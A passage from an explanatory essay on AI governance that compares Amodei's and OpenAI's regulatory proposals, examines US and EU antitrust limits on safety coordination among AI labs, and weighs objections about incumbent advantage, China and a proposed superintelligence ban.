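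Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He would also keep existing liability, so a company that obeyed the law but failed to take reasonable care would still have to pay for the resulting harm. The summaries include no duty to disclose when competition influenced a decision, but the assessments and the evaluators' access would leave a better record for anyone trying to find out whether it had.

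The speed limit addresses competition most directly. By the earlier estimate, a six-week delay by one laboratory lowers its chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to about 47%. If both have to wait, the chance stays at 50%. Anthropic is trying a shorter version alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it can't use that model for research to make later models more capable, though it can use it for safety work. If a law also covered only models that advance the frontier, a follower could catch up while the leader waited. Leaders would dislike that, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a closer follower also makes the leader less careful.

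Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. It calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people, though these limits could rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before its models passed each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that such standards must be shared because otherwise progress puts "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", which is also A's complaint about B.

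According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. An agreement without penalties adds nothing to P, so it could work only in an assurance game, and only if each developer could verify what the others did. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures so that others can check what it does, but outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code.

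On OpenAI's behalf, Lehane asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules and described industry standards as an addition to them. Diario TI therefore contrasts the two plans a little too sharply. It says they differ mainly in who decides, with Amodei relying on law and OpenAI on an agreement among laboratories.

### What rivals may lawfully agree

An agreement among laboratories also has to comply with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on engineers competing on price before a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court answered that arguments against competition itself belonged in Congress. Laboratories would be making a similar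 argument if they defended a joint pause by saying that competition makes AI dangerous. Amodei admitted in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Much of what rivals might want to tell one another about safety is less risky than a joint pause. The table is a rough guide to US law:

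| What rivals share or agree | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws, incidents and test methods | Low | The information helps companies protect people and reveals little about their commercial plans |
| A voluntary technical standard, open to all | Usually low | Courts weigh its benefits against any harm to competition, such as shutting out a rival |
| Prices, customers, launch dates or plans to relax a safeguard | High | Each company can adjust its plans to the other's without an explicit agreement |
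| A joint delay, or a joint refusal to sell something | Very high | It directly limits what customers can buy |
| A joint request for new laws | Low | Courts protect the right to petition the government |

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies more dependent on past cases. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the company's plan.

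Companies can break competition law by agreeing not to exceed a safety standard. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal requirement, although all three had the technology. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. AI developers that agreed to meet a common threshold and go no further could also break the law.

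A public statement can lead to an antitrust case even if no competitor agrees to anything. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts and had one main rival. On a call with analysts, its chief executive had described terms on which the company would stop fighting for that rival's customers, and had warned that the price war would resume if the rival didn't go along. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, which it can challenge even if nobody accepts, and Valassis settled.

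"We will relax if they do" could count as signalling for a similar reason. The statement also implies that the company will keep its restrictions if its rivals keep theirs. Since relaxing a restriction is normally a form of competition, this is an offer to limit competition together. In the earlier example, A's competitor clause deterred B from relaxing because B understood that offer. A clause that is a more effective deterrent therefore also looks more like an invitation to coordinate. Developers can reply that they publish these clauses to inform the public. It is uncertain how a court would weigh that, although a safety framework has a much more obvious public purpose than a remark about coupon prices.

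The specimen disclosure has the same weakness. In it, A announced that it would restore its filter within a week if B restored its own, and a cautious lawyer would probably delete that line. A could instead give the condition to a regulator confidentially, or tie the reversal only to its audit results. A statute requiring the information would also make publication safer.

The Accord doesn't solve the problem, even though its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved, so only a law can provide a dependable exemption from antitrust law.

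Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for such an exemption "a ruse" and argue for structuring safety talks without one until Washington takes the lead. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption broad enough to cover launch dates would let two developers postpone expensive new models and keep selling the old ones at a profitable price, with safety as the excuse. Companies can already share incident reports and ask for legislation together, so they need an exemption mainly for joint delays. Congress could permit those narrowly, with officials present and minutes published, or set the delay itself so that the companies would not need to agree on one.

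### Objections to common rules

A law can also protect the companies that help to write it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for laboratories with "armies of lawyers" let incumbents shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He adds that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Karpf, who wants stronger regulation, also thinks Amodei consistently favours rules that would give Anthropic an advantage.

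Lehane's answer is to apply the rules only to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier. That spares small companies today, but the rules would still burden one that tried to catch up. Suppose complying costs every company the same amount each year. If that amount is 2% of an established developer's revenue, it is 20% of the revenue of a new rival one-tenth the size. A government could narrow the gap by paying for the tests. The incumbents' interest in a rule is a reason to examine its details, but it doesn't show that the rule fails to protect anyone.

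Other critics fear that American rules would help China. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. One 90-day wait would use up at most half of a six-month lead, but waits for two successive models could use up all of it. The real loss would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait. The objection is therefore weak against one short delay but much stronger against repeated delays that China doesn't match. Amodei accepts part of the objection and combines his speed limit with tighter export controls on advanced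 chips.

Representative Greg Casar thinks that slowing down is not enough. According to Common Dreams, he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, because Casar believes people must not build AI "too powerful for humans to control". If people can never control such a system, a waiting period only postpones the disaster. A ban that everyone obeyed would also end the race, since no company could win by building the system first.

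A ban would be much harder to enforce with fines than a rule about a filter, because breaking it could be so profitable. In the earlier race, whoever built the system first earned 1,000. If inspectors found and stopped a secret project one time in four, the only company to break the ban would still expect to earn 750. A fine would have to exceed 3,000 to deter it, which a company with a yearly revenue of 100 could not pay. Casar's ban would therefore depend on inspectors finding secret projects before they were finished, and on other countries enforcing the ban too.
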